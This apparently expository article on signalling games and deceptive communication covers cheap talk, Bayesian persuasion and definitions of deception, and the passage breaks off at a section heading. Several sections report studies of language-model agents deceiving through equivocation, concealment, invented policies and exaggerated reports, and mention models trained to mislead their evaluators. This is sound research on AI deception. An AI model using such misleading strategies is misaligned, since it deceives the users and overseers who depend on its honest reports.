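# How the Bandwidth and Form of Communication Channels Shape Learned Deception Between Agents

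## What is a deceptive signal, and which properties of a channel could affect it?

Deceptive signalling occurs when an agent with information (the sender) sends or withholds a signal so that another agent (the receiver) acts on a false belief, to the sender's advantage. Economists study it in markets, biologists in fireflies, and computer scientists in robots and, more recently, in language-model agents, which are programs that use a large language model to read messages, write replies and choose actions. Signals pass through a channel, which can be wide or narrow, be noisy or clean, take few or many resources to use, and carry anything from a single flash to pages of prose. Engineers can usually change a channel more easily than the interests of the agents that use it, so it matters whether changing the channel affects how much deception the agents learn.

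### A game with two states and two messages

The philosopher David Lewis introduced the standard model, the signalling game, in 1969, and Brian Skyrms later applied it to agents whose interests conflict. The sender observes which of several states the world is in and sends a message. The receiver sees only the message and picks an action. The state and the action together determine each agent's reward. In Lewis's version, both agents prefer the same action in every state, so the sender has no reason to mislead the receiver.

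When the agents' interests conflict, however, the sender can gain from a false message. Suppose a seller knows whether a machine is sound or faulty, each with probability 1/2, and can send one of two messages, "sound" or "faulty". The buyer then buys or declines. Buying a sound machine gains the buyer 1, buying a faulty one loses the buyer 2, and declining is worth 0. The seller gains 1 from any sale. With no message, the buyer should decline, since buying yields ½ × 1 − ½ × 2 = −½ on average. If sellers always told the truth, the buyer would buy only when the message was "sound". A seller with a faulty machine could then gain 1 instead of 0 by sending "sound".

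Let q be the share of faulty machines that sellers call sound, while sellers of sound machines always say so. Bayes' rule, the rule for revising a probability on new evidence, gives the buyer's trust in the message:

P(sound | "sound") = ½ ÷ (½ + ½q) = 1 ÷ (1 + q)

| Faulty machines called sound (q) | Probability that "sound" is true | Buyer's average gain from buying on "sound" | Information in the message (bits) |
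|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| 75% | 0.57 | −0.29 | 0.14 |
| 100% | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.00 |

A channel's capacity, or bandwidth, is the most information it can carry. With k distinct noiseless messages, that is log₂ k bits per use, so two messages can carry at most one bit. The information they actually carry is the mutual information between state and message, the amount by which the message reduces the buyer's uncertainty. *Communication and Common Interest* (Godfrey-Smith and Martínez, 2013) applies the same measure to states and the receiver's acts, which shows whether the receiver uses the messages at all. False messages reduce the information that the seller's channel carries but leave its capacity at one bit.

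A buyer who knows q should follow the message when q is at most 50% and ignore it when q is higher. But q does not settle at 50%, because each seller of a faulty machine gains by lying as long as buyers follow the message. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. In a separating equilibrium, different types of sender send different messages, while in a pooling equilibrium all types send the same one. No separating equilibrium exists here, because sellers of faulty machines would switch to saying "sound". In every equilibrium the buyer declines whatever the seller says, so sellers of sound machines lose their sales too.

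Suppose one property of the channel changes, so that each false "sound" lowers its sender's payoff by 0.4. There is now an equilibrium in which sellers of faulty machines lie half the time and buyers accept "sound" 40% of the time. A lie then earns 0.4 × 1 − 0.4 = 0, the same as the truth, and the buyer is indifferent at q = 50%. In a partially honest equilibrium like this one, some of the worse types copy the better ones some of the time. The message now carries 0.31 bits, and some machines are sold.

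### When does a signal deceive?

Researchers disagree about what makes a signal deceptive, even though the example seems easy to judge. *Deception as Mimicry* divides the definitions into those made for humans, which rely on what the deceiver thinks, and general ones that can also cover other organisms.

On the traditional account, a deceiver intentionally causes a false belief. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) gives a version for AI systems, due to Ward and colleagues, with three conditions: the sender intentionally causes the receiver's decision, the receiver holds a false belief, and the sender does not share it. Deception does not require a false statement, since a true remark or a strategic silence can also mislead the receiver.

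Skyrms dropped the requirement that the sender intend to deceive. *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, by Fallis and Lewis, restates his view that a signal is deceptive if it misleads the receiver and the sender benefits as a result. Benefit replaces intention as the way to separate deception from accident, because a process such as natural selection keeps a misleading signal in use if it benefits the sender. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, adopts the same kind of definition for machines and leaves open whether they have intentions.

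The sender-benefit definition requires that a signal mislead the receiver and benefit the sender, and both conditions are hard to define. Skyrms counted a signal as misleading if it raised the probability of any false state. Fallis and Lewis object with a shell game in which a ball lies under one of three cups, and you lift the third and find it empty. Your probabilities move from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2, 0), so one false possibility has become more likely even though you have only gained information. They require instead that the signal make the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall. Whether the sender benefits depends on the baseline. In one of their examples, a misleading message lowers the receiver's probability for the true state from 1/2 to 1/3 and earns the sender 4. Full disclosure would have earned 0 and an uninformative message 12, so the sender profits relative to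 disclosure, but the message looks like a mistake relative to saying nothing useful.

Accounts of deception disagree about fireflies. Females of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flashes of *Photinus* females, lure *Photinus* males and eat them. On the traditional account this is not deception, because a firefly has no intentions about beliefs. On Skyrms's account it clearly is. Fallis and Lewis accept Skyrms's general view but conclude that the flash is not deceptive, at least once the mimicry has reached equilibrium. The flash then rules out an empty meadow and raises the probabilities of a mate and a predator in the same proportion, so the male's probabilities become more accurate. When the mimicry was new, the flash did mislead. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist*, a forum post, raises the obvious problem that a lure would stop being deceptive as soon as its victims had taken it into account.

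Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, draws a cleaner distinction between the two. A lie is a message whose accepted meaning the sender believes false, whatever its effect on the receiver. A message deceives if another available message would have left the receiver's beliefs closer to the truth. When the seller at q = 100% calls a faulty machine sound, that is still a lie, but it leaves the buyer at the prior probability of 1/2, so Fallis and Lewis would find nobody misled. On Sobel's test, the lie deceives if the buyer would have believed an admission of fault, but not if the buyer ignores every message. The test also covers omission, the leaving out of a relevant fact, which Sobel classes as truth but not the whole truth.

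Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed another criterion, which Fallis and Lewis also reject. He counts a use of a signal as deceptive if it would undermine the signalling were it more common. The seller's lies fit this criterion, because the buyer stops trusting the seller once they exceed 50%. *Deception in Sender–Receiver Games* (2015) counters with games in which deceptive signals can be arbitrarily frequent without stopping the transfer of information. In *Deception as Cooperation*, Martínez argues that sender-benefit definitions classify too much as deceptive. A sender and receiver who share a channel but want somewhat different things from it must divide its use between them, and these definitions count some perfectly cooperative divisions as deceptive.

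A sender-benefit definition that counts omission, with lies recorded separately, is the most useful for questions about channels. A channel's designer can observe messages, actions and payoffs, but seldom intentions. A definition limited to false statements would also classify a channel as honest when its senders had merely learned to omit information.

### Why measured rates differ

The definition of deception can determine an experiment's result. *Trilemma* (2026) followed 135 language-model agents that pursued one of two tasks and could come under pressure to explain their preference. Forty-one (30%) made false claims. Another 66 misdirected their partners without stating a specific falsehood, and counting them raises the rate to 79%. The last 28 kept silent or declined to give reasons. *Trilemma* treats them as honest, but a definition that includes withholding information could classify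 many of them as deceptive too.

Equivocation, a vague or evasive statement, raises the same problem. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) studies 1,100 text games of *Among Us*, in which hidden impostors try to keep the crew from voting them out. Llama 3.2 played every role. The paper distinguishes falsification ("I was in Medbay the whole time", from an agent that was elsewhere), concealment (mentioning finished tasks but not the killing nearby) and equivocation ("I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened"). Equivocation made up 91.2% of the deceptive utterances, falsification 2.2% and concealment 0.7%. The concealment figure is probably low because the method labels utterances, and an omission leaves little to label.

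Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) use a broad definition of deception. In *Four Bridges*, a game where only one agent knows which room is dangerous, they count that agent as deceptive if it neither shares the knowledge nor uses it to help the others. They report deception in 73% of 392 runs, of which only one fell into their category for false statements. *ASSERT* (2026), a method for auditing AI systems, rejected a count of outright falsehoods because it would miss omissions and unjustified agreement that create the same false impression.

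The same dialogues can get different deception scores depending on the measure. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) scored conversations, such as one between a house seller and a buyer, in several ways. One score counts false utterances. Another adds up all changes in the listener's beliefs, whether toward or away from the truth, so an honest and informative seller scores badly. Their own measure, the distance between the listener's beliefs and the truth, agreed with human judgments better than the others did.

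Even under a strict definition, outputs can look deceptive when no tendency to deceive produced them. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a program that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and a second to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it trades and does not admit it, though nothing in the program favours misleading anyone. Shkolnikov proposes comparing two kinds of false report. Denying a trade that took place protects the gains, while admitting one that never happened protects nothing, so a model that leans only towards the first falsehood is responding to the advantage. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) guards against mistaking ignorance for deception by giving a customer-service agent a record showing that a refund is due. If the agent then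 invents a policy to refuse it, missing information cannot explain the falsehood.

### Seven properties of a channel

The cost of a lie was one property that changed the seller's game. Others could too:

- Capacity: a lamp that is on or off carries one bit per use, and a code of eight words carries three.
- Noise: a garbled digit turns an honest price into a wrong one, and the reader cannot tell it from a lie.
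- Cost: a warranty is dearer for the maker of a bad product than for the maker of a good one.
- Verifiability: in what economists call disclosure games, as Sobel describes them, a sender can withhold facts but cannot make false claims.
- Bindingness: in a resource game by Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, agents declare whom they will attack and remain free to do otherwise.
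- Form: a call varies continuously in pitch, an order form has fixed fields, and a reference for a student can be a number, a bare yes or no, or a letter in free text, the case that Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion*, model.
- Audience: a bidder can make one offer that all rivals read, or a different private promise to each.

Cheap talk fixes three of these properties, since its messages are free to send, bind nobody and cannot be checked. Much of the theory rests on Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's model of this setting. The definition leaves capacity and form open, so a one-bit lamp and an unlimited chat can both be cheap talk. In practice, the properties also tend to change together. An experiment that replaces a menu of two messages with free text raises the capacity, changes the form and makes room for equivocation, so we cannot tell from a difference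 in deception between the two arms which change produced it.

### Three ways of learning to deceive

Fireflies evolved their lures without planning them. Natural selection makes a signal more common when it earns more than the average signal sent in the same state. Fallis and Lewis give an example in which a shortage of signals is enough to start deception. Three types of female would all do best if males knew their type, but there are only two signals, so the second and third types share one. A female of the second type earns 2 with the shared signal but 5 with the first type's signal, so the false signal spreads. Once every female of the second type uses it, males read it as "first or second type", and it no longer misleads them. With a third signal, all three types could have identified themselves and earned 10.

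Reward during training works similarly, but faster. A learning algorithm strengthens whatever outputs score well, including misleading ones. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* cites earlier work in which optimisation for human approval taught language models to mislead the people evaluating them. Reward can also favour one kind of deception over another. Milkowski and Weninger suggest that safety training penalises open falsehood but mostly does not penalise hedging and omission, which would fit the lopsided figures from *Among Us*.

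A trained language model may deceive in the first round of a new game, before the game's payoffs could have taught it anything. Casey and colleagues speculate that models learn what deception looks like from human text, and that later training by reward encourages deception where it is rewarded. Shkolnikov adds that the prompt may supply the strategy, so deception in a new setting doesn't prove that the model devised it.

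These routes let a channel influence deception in different ways. A channel that makes lying unrewarding can gradually reduce it over many rounds of selection or training. Once a model's weights no longer change, the channel can affect it only through what the model reads, including instructions about the rules. Such instructions can matter a good deal. In the game studied by Bhandary and colleagues, agents deceived even without permission to lie, and explicit permission mainly increased bluffing and diversion.

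## How much can free, uncheckable messages convey when interests conflict?

The seller of machines wanted a sale whatever the machine's condition, so free messages conveyed nothing. Many conflicts are milder. For example, a project leader may know how much money a project needs and want somewhat more, but not an unlimited amount. Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out in *Strategic Information Transmission* how much such a sender can convey by cheap talk, and the standard example of their game has an exact solution.

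### The Crawford–Sobel game

The state t can be any number between 0 and 1, all equally likely. Let it be the project's true need in millions. The leader (the sender) knows t and sends a message. The finance office (the receiver) reads the message and sets a budget a. Each has a squared-error loss:

Receiver's loss = (a − t)²

Sender's loss = (a − t − b)²

The office does best when the budget equals the need, and the leader does best when the budget exceeds the need by b. The bias b measures the conflict of interest, and both sides know its value.

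The office cannot trust exact reports. Suppose b = 0.2 and the office believes every report. The leader of a project that needs 0.3 then reports 0.5 and gets their ideal budget. If the office learns to subtract 0.2 from every report, the leader reports 0.7 instead. No correction solves this, because any code that reveals t exactly also contains a message for t + 0.2, which the leader would rather send.

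Coarser messages can still convey information. Suppose the office grants one of two budgets, depending on the message. The leader prefers whichever is nearer to t + b, so the leader seeks the low budget when t is below some boundary and the high one when t is above it. The same reasoning applies to any number of budgets. In equilibrium, the office learns from a message only which interval t lies in, and its best reply is to grant the midpoint of that interval.

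The boundaries have to fall in particular places. A leader whose project sits exactly on a boundary must be indifferent between the budgets on either side, so the leader's ideal, b above the boundary, must lie halfway between two midpoints. If the lower interval has length ℓ and the upper one ℓ′, the midpoints lie ℓ/2 below the boundary and ℓ′/2 above it, and the point halfway between them is (ℓ′ − ℓ)/4 above it. Setting this equal to b gives ℓ′ = ℓ + 4b, so each interval is longer than the last by 4b. If there are N intervals and the first has length ℓ₁, they fill the range from 0 to 1 when

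Nℓ₁ + 2N(N − 1)b = 1

Since ℓ₁ must be positive, N has to satisfy 2N(N − 1)b < 1.

At b = 0.2, the left side of that condition is 0.8 for two intervals and 2.4 for three, so at most two intervals are possible. The first interval has length (1 − 0.8)/2 = 0.1, and the second has length 0.9. The leader in effect says "below 0.1" or "above 0.1", and the office grants 0.05 or 0.55. A leader whose project needs exactly 0.1 would like 0.3, which is halfway between the two grants. The message conveys −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47 bits.

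The office's average squared error within an interval of length ℓ is ℓ²/12, and t falls in that interval with probability ℓ. The office's expected loss is therefore (0.1³ + 0.9³)/12 = 0.0608. Without communication, it would grant 0.5 every time, and its expected loss would be 1/12, or 0.0833.

| Bias b | Most intervals possible | Boundaries | Bits conveyed | Receiver's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
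| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 2.55 | 0.0033 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.01, 0.18, 0.51 | 1.53 | 0.0132 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.01, 0.35 | 1.01 | 0.0263 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.0352 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.0608 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0 | 0.0833 |

The mistrust also hurts the leader, who would do better on average if unable to exaggerate. In equilibrium, the leader's expected loss is the office's expected loss plus b², for a total of 0.1008 at b = 0.2. If the office always learned the truth, the leader would lose only b², or 0.04.

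### The conflict sets the limit

Two messages fit through a one-bit channel, which could carry much more than 0.47 bits. If the leader honestly reported which half of the range t was in, the message would carry a full bit and the office's loss would fall to 0.0208. But the office would then grant 0.25 for the lower half and 0.75 for the upper, and every leader whose project needed between 0.3 and 0.5 would claim the upper half.

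Allowing more messages does not help either. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, a set of notes on cheap talk, shows that one can rename every message after the action it leads to without disturbing the equilibrium, so messages that lead to the same action count as one. In the budget game, any two equilibrium actions must also differ by at least 2b, because the sender's ideal at the boundary between them is b above the boundary and the lower action is no higher than the boundary. At b = 0.2, a channel with a thousand noiseless messages therefore conveys no more than a channel with two. Noise or a mediator can shift this limit. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found errors in the original proof that such interval equilibria exist and supplied a correct one.

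The table shows the most that cheap talk can convey in equilibrium, but agents may convey less. In a babbling equilibrium, the sender's messages don't depend on the state and the receiver ignores them, so neither gains by changing strategy alone. Babbling is an equilibrium at every level of conflict, even with no conflict. There is one equilibrium for each number of intervals from one (babbling) up to the maximum, so there are two equilibria at b = 0.2 and seven at b = 0.01. Both agents do better on average with more intervals, which is one reason to expect the most informative equilibrium.

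Wolitzky gives another reason, due to Chen, Kartik and Sobel: an equilibrium is implausible if the sender with the lowest state would rather reveal it. The leader of a project that needs nothing would like to receive 0.2. Babbling yields 0.5, which is 0.3 too much, while admitting that the project needs nothing would, if believed, yield 0, which is only 0.2 too little. Babbling therefore fails the test. The two-interval equilibrium passes because it yields 0.05, which is closer to 0.2 than 0 is.

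The limit depends partly on the sender being able to exaggerate slightly. If needs came only in steps of 0.25, a leader with a bias of 0.1 would tell the exact truth, because claiming the next step up would overshoot what the leader wants by 0.15, while the truth falls short by only 0.1.

Informative cheap talk also requires that different senders want different actions. Sobel (2007), in *Cheap Talk*, points out that otherwise they would all send whichever message worked best, which rules out cheap talk about quality. This is why the machine seller could convey nothing. But the same seller could convey something about two machines. In an example that Wolitzky takes from Chakraborty and Harbaugh, a buyer will buy at most one of two goods, whose values to the buyer are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The seller knows both values and gains equally from selling either good, so it loses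 nothing by saying which is better. If the buyer's alternative to buying is also worth a uniform random amount, this single bit raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3, and both sides gain. Wolitzky notes, however, that if the seller's own preferences varied slightly, the message would probably depend on those preferences instead of the goods' values.

### How much common interest does communication need?

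The budget game has one kind of conflict, a constant pull in one direction. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez studied many kinds of conflict by generating games at random. Each game had three equally likely states, three messages that were free to send, and three acts. Each agent's payoff from each act in each state was a random whole number from 0 to 99.

Godfrey-Smith and Martínez's measure of common interest, C, uses only the order in which the agents rank the acts. Three acts make three pairs in each of the three states, or nine pairs in all, and C is the share of pairs that both agents rank the same way. It equals 1 when their rankings agree in every state and 0 when they are reversed in every state. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez used a computer to search 1,500 games at each level of C for an equilibrium in which the receiver's acts carried some information about the state.

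The share of games with such an equilibrium rose steadily with C. Only a small minority had one at low values of C, though a few had one even at C = 0. The share stayed below 100% at C = 1 because in about a ninth of those games the same act is best in every state, so the receiver has no use for a message. The search method can miss equilibria, so the true shares may be higher.

Godfrey-Smith and Martínez constructed a simple game to show how communication can survive reversed rankings. Each cell gives the sender's payoff and then the receiver's:

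| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 5, 5 | 2, 4 | 2, 1 |
| Act 2 | 6, 0 | 0, 6 | 3, 0 |
| Act 3 | 0, 6 | 6, 0 | 0, 3 |

The sender uses two messages, x and y. It sends x in state 1, y in state 3, and either one with equal probability in state 2. The receiver answers x with act 1, and answers y with act 2 two-thirds of the time and act 3 otherwise. In state 1 the receiver would do slightly better with act 3, but x might also have come from state 2, where act 3 earns the receiver nothing. After x, act 1 earns the receiver 4.67 on average and act 3 earns 4. The ambiguity of x thus keeps the receiver from switching to act 3, and the acts still carry 0.67 bits of information about the state, out of a possible 1.58.

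This result is weaker than it looks. In state 1 both agents get 5 from act 1, almost as much as from their favourite acts, and a measure based on rankings misses that shared interest. With a finer measure that included it, some games still had zero common interest and some communication. The equilibrium is also fragile, since the receiver could answer y with act 1 without lowering its own payoff, and the information would then be lost. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez do not claim any such equilibrium for games in which one agent's gain is always the other's loss. In those games, as Wolitzky notes, every equilibrium gives both agents the same payoffs as babbling.

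Learners may never reach an equilibrium, however. Suppose that interests are wholly opposed and that senders' messages happen to correlate with the state. Receivers learn to exploit the correlation, so senders gain by swapping which message they send in each state. Receivers then learn the new code, which gives senders a reason to swap again. While this cycle continues, messages usually carry some information, although their meaning keeps changing. Elliott Wagner demonstrated this in 2012 in a game with payoffs like those of rock-paper-scissors, where strategies spread in proportion to their success. The populations never settled, and the messages continued to carry partial information.

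Martínez and Godfrey-Smith (2015), in *Common Interest and Signaling Games*, also modeled evolving strategies instead of analyzing equilibria. Common interest strongly predicted how much information passed between the agents, but in rare cases a substantial amount passed even when they had almost no common interest.

### People tell more of the truth than the theory predicts

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2017), a survey of decades of experiments in which people play these games, reports that less information passes as interests diverge, as Crawford and Sobel predicted. It also reports systematic over-communication, in which senders reveal more and receivers trust more than in the most informative equilibrium. The survey lists one exception, an experiment with a market for the information.

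*Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (Cai and Wang, 2003) reports one of the clearest tests, run mostly with undergraduates in Los Angeles. The sender saw a secret number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9) and sent a message about it, and the receiver then chose a number from 1 to 9. Receivers earned most when their choice matched the secret number, and senders earned most when the choice exceeded it by d. No two people were paired more than once, so senders could not benefit from building a reputation for honesty. In the table, a correlation of 1 means a perfect positive linear relation between two quantities, and 0 means no linear relation.

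| Conflict d | Secret number and message: predicted | Actual | Secret number and receiver's choice: predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.21 |

At d = 4 babbling is the only equilibrium, yet messages carried information and receivers acted on it. Receivers earned 65.8 points a round on average, less than the 71.6 they could have expected from ignoring every message and choosing 5. Senders earned 36.9, against 29.5 in equilibrium. Receivers could have benefited from the messages, but they did not discount them enough. When the message was "5", for instance, the secret number was 1 in 44% of cases and averaged 3.25. Cai and Wang found no clear sign of learning even over 31 rounds.

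Blume and colleagues describe a similar result from an experiment by Forsythe, Lundholm and Rietz, in which sellers knew the quality of an asset and could make free claims about it. In theory the claims should have had no effect, but more trades took place, mainly because buyers believed inflated claims and bid too much. The number of completed trades alone would therefore overstate how well the channel worked.

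Cai and Wang explain the pattern by different depths of reasoning. The simplest senders tell the truth, and the simplest receivers believe them. A sender one step up expects to be believed, so it names the action it wants, which is the truth plus d. A receiver one step up subtracts d, and so on. About 75% of the participants consistently fitted one of these types. On this account, over-communication comes partly from people who have not thought the game through and partly from people who are honest. Wang, Spezio and Camerer, in *Pinocchio's Pupil*, also found over-communication, and used eye-tracking to show that senders looked at their own payoffs much more than at the receiver's. The senders' pupils dilated more when the deception was larger, which Blume and colleagues read as a sign of guilt or mental effort. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found similar over-communication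 in Taiwan.

### Language models in the sender's role

Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, tested eight language models with the budget game's exact payoffs. Each model read the state, the bias and both payoff rules, then sent one short message. The bias was 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.12, and each combination of model, bias and prompt used the same 200 states. The three basic prompts were a neutral one, one that told the model to maximise its own payoff, and one that stressed honesty. Hasani Balyani and colleagues fixed a plan in advance for 12,000 messages from four models, then added four newer reasoning models and further prompts, bringing the total to 39,569 messages. They excluded Llama-3.3-70B from the pooled results because 16.4% of its messages broke the required format.

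The models' messages conveyed far more information than any equilibrium allows. The first two columns of figures below give the information in the messages as a share of full revelation. The last two give the receiver's expected loss in equilibrium and its loss, b², if it takes a report of "state plus bias" at face value.

| Bias b | Information in equilibrium | Information from the models | Receiver's loss in equilibrium | Receiver's loss if it believes "state plus bias" |
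|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 53% | 96% | 0.0033 | 0.0001 |
| 0.04 | 33% | 91% | 0.0132 | 0.0016 |
| 0.08 | 22% | 85% | 0.0263 | 0.0064 |
| 0.12 | 18% | 82% | 0.0352 | 0.0144 |

The models typically sent the state plus the bias. For example, when the state was 0.50 and the bias was 0.12, they sent "0.62". Telling the models to maximise their payoff or to be honest made almost no difference.

Calling this truthful would be a stretch. If "0.62" means that the state is 0.62, it is a lie, and it moves a trusting receiver exactly as far as the sender wants. It could also be a recommendation, since the prompts did not specify what a number meant. In both cases, the models acted like Cai and Wang's one-step senders, which name the action they want as if the receiver would believe them. The lies are frequent but do little damage, because they are small and predictable. A receiver that knows the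 bias can subtract it and lose nothing, and even a trusting one does better than in equilibrium, as the last column shows.

Hasani Balyani and colleagues also tested whether the models could play the equilibrium. When a prompt gave the right number of intervals, the four reasoning models named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the bias, while the four older models almost never did. Some of the reasoning models' success may be recall, since the formula is well known. In a control, the prompt gave more intervals than any equilibrium could have. Gemini 3.5 Flash still named an interval from the true equilibrium in 9% to 35% of messages, while no other model did so in more than 2%. GPT-5.5 had named correct intervals in 65% to 80% of messages when given the right number. It may have worked out the equilibrium, or it may just have divided the range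 into as many intervals as the prompt asked for.

Vagueness was not profitable in these experiments, so the results do not show that the models prefer honesty to profitable vagueness. The receiver was a statistical procedure, fitted afterwards to the messages and the true states, so it removed any constant exaggeration. Against such a receiver, the sender loses b² by revealing everything and more by using the equilibrium intervals. Accordingly, telling the models the number of intervals raised their own losses in 29 of 32 comparisons. The models also never played repeatedly against a receiver that grew suspicious, which in theory is what makes exact reporting break down. Hasani Balyani and colleagues say the next experiment should make vagueness profitable.

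## Does a wider or cleaner channel help the deceiver or the deceived?

Extra messages soon became useless in the budget game because the finance office could not trust finer reports. But in that game neither side could commit to a rule beforehand, and every message arrived as sent. If the sender can commit, a wider channel mostly helps the sender. If the receiver can commit, it can recover more of the truth, up to a limit set by their conflict of interest. If neither can commit, a slightly noisier channel may help both.

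### A sender who commits to a rule

In Bayesian persuasion, a model that Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced in 2011, the sender chooses a rule for sending messages before learning the state. The receiver knows the rule, and the sender cannot change it later. A company is in roughly this position if it lets an outside laboratory run a fixed test on its products and publish the results, whatever they are.

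*Persuasion with limited communication capacity* (Le Treust and Tomala, 2019) gives the example of a firm that wants investors to approve as many of its projects as possible. Each project is good or bad with probability 1/2. Investors gain 1 from approving a good project, lose 7 from approving a bad one and get 0 from rejecting. They therefore approve a project only if its probability of being good is at least 7/8, the point at which they break even (7/8 × 1 − 1/8 × 7 = 0). They reject everything if they hear nothing and approve half of the projects if they learn the whole truth.

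The firm can do better than the truth. It commits to a test that passes every good project and one in seven of the bad ones. The probability that a project with a pass is good is then

½ ÷ (½ + ½ × 1/7) = 7/8

which is just enough. Investors approve 4/7 of the projects, or 57%, and on average they gain nothing from doing so. Nobody has misled them about the rule, and they know that one approved project in eight is bad. Yet each time a bad project passes, the investors' belief moves away from the truth, from 1/2 to 7/8, and the firm benefits. The seller of machines would have liked to do the same, but without commitment the seller's word was worth nothing.

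Suppose the firm can send only one yes-or-no message for every two projects. It could drop half its projects and run the old test on the rest, which gets 2/7 of all its projects approved. It does better by pairing projects and sending "yes" whenever both are good, never when both are bad, and one time in six when only one is good. The probability of a "yes" is 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/6 = 1/3, and each project in the pair is then good with probability 7/8, so investors approve both. By coding many projects together, the firm can get the share approved close to 0.519.

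| Firm's messages | Share of projects approved | Investors' average gain per project |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| One per two projects, half the projects dropped | 0.286 | 0 |
| One per two projects, in pairs | 0.333 | 0 |
| One per two projects, many coded together | up to 0.519 | 0 |
| One per project | 0.571 | 0 |
| One per project, always truthful | 0.500 | 0.5 |

Le Treust and Tomala solve for the firm's payoff, not the investors'. The last column follows from their numbers, because investors expect to break even on every approved project. In this example, the firm takes the whole benefit of a wider channel. Its preferred test conveys 0.69 bits per project, so it gains nothing from capacity beyond that. Below that point, the limit affects the firm like a charge for each bit.

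Noise cannot help a sender who commits to a signaling rule. Le Treust and Tomala point out that if random errors were useful, the sender could have written them into the rule.

### What one more message is worth

Aybas and Turkel (2021), in *Persuasion with Coarse Communication*, limit a committed sender to k distinct messages and ask how much another would add. Let V(k) be the sender's best average payoff with k messages, on a scale where its worst outcome counts as 0. Their bound is

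V(k + 1) − V(k) ≤ 2 ÷ (k − 1) × V(k)

Adding a fourth message to three increases what the sender gets by at most 2/2, or 100%, while adding a twelfth to eleven increases it by at most 2/10, or 20%.

The bound comes from merging messages. Under the sender's best rule with k + 1 messages, the two messages that contribute least to the sender's average payoff together contribute at most 2/(k + 1) of the total. If the sender merges these two into one, the receiver reads the other k − 1 messages as before, so their contributions don't change, and the merged message contributes at least 0. The sender therefore keeps at least (k − 1)/(k + 1) of the total with k messages, which rearranges to the bound.

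This bound is only an upper limit, and the actual gain can vary from one added message to the next. Suppose customers have one of three needs, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and a different product serves each need. The seller knows each customer's need and gains 1 from any sale, and a customer buys a product only if at least 80% sure that it is the right one. With two messages, the seller's best rule is to recommend the first product to everyone who needs it and to a quarter of the others. That recommendation reaches 5/8 of customers and is right for exactly 80% of them. The remaining customers get the other message and buy nothing. With three messages, the seller can name the right product for each customer and sell to everyone. The third message therefore raises the seller's payoff by 60%, while the bound allows an increase of up to 200%.

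A third message also removes the seller's reason to mislead, but the customers may still not benefit. Customers who are exactly 80% sure are indifferent between buying and not buying, so they gain nothing under the two-message rule. With three messages, the seller would sell to everyone whether it told the truth every time or was wrong 20% of the time. The customers' gain from the third message could therefore range from nothing to the full value of knowing the truth.

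Aybas and Turkel suggest that credit rating agencies pad a favourable category in the same way. They cite data from Griffin and Tang on 916 collateralised debt obligations (securities backed by pools of debt) issued between 1997 and 2007. On average, a large rating agency gave its top grade to 75.5% of each deal, while its own model implied 63.4%. The pattern fits a sender who fills the top category as far as it can before buyers balk, though an agency competing for fees might have been generous without any such calculation.

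A receiver can sometimes do better when the sender has fewer messages. Aybas and Turkel (2024), in a later version of *Persuasion with Coarse Communication*, show this with an advertiser that chooses which advertisement each customer sees. The product is a strong match for 25% of customers, a weak match for 10% and no match for 65%. Customers buy if they are at least two-thirds sure of a strong match, and click without buying if they are at least two-thirds sure of a weak one. The advertiser values clicks and purchases equally. With the payoffs that Aybas and Turkel chose for their example, the results are as follows:

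| What the advertiser can send | Customers who click or buy | Customers' average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| One advertisement for everyone | 0% | 4.2 |
| Two, with weak matches added to the buyers | 37.5% | 56.3 |
| Two, with only non-matches added to the buyers | 37.5% | 31.3 |
| Three | 52.5% | 43.8 |
| The whole truth | 35% | 70.0 |

The advertiser can pad each audience until a third of it does not belong there. With three advertisements, it needs the weak matches for their own audience, so it pads both audiences with people the product does not suit. With two, it can pad the audience of buyers with weak matches, who still benefit somewhat from the purchase. Customers do better with two advertisements than with three.

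However, the advertiser earns the same in the second and third rows, and in the third the customers do worse than with three advertisements. A small change in preferences could make the advertiser prefer either one. The example proves that limiting messages can protect the receiver. Aybas and Turkel work out when it does for this family of payoffs, but the question remains open for persuasion in general.

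### A receiver who commits to a rule

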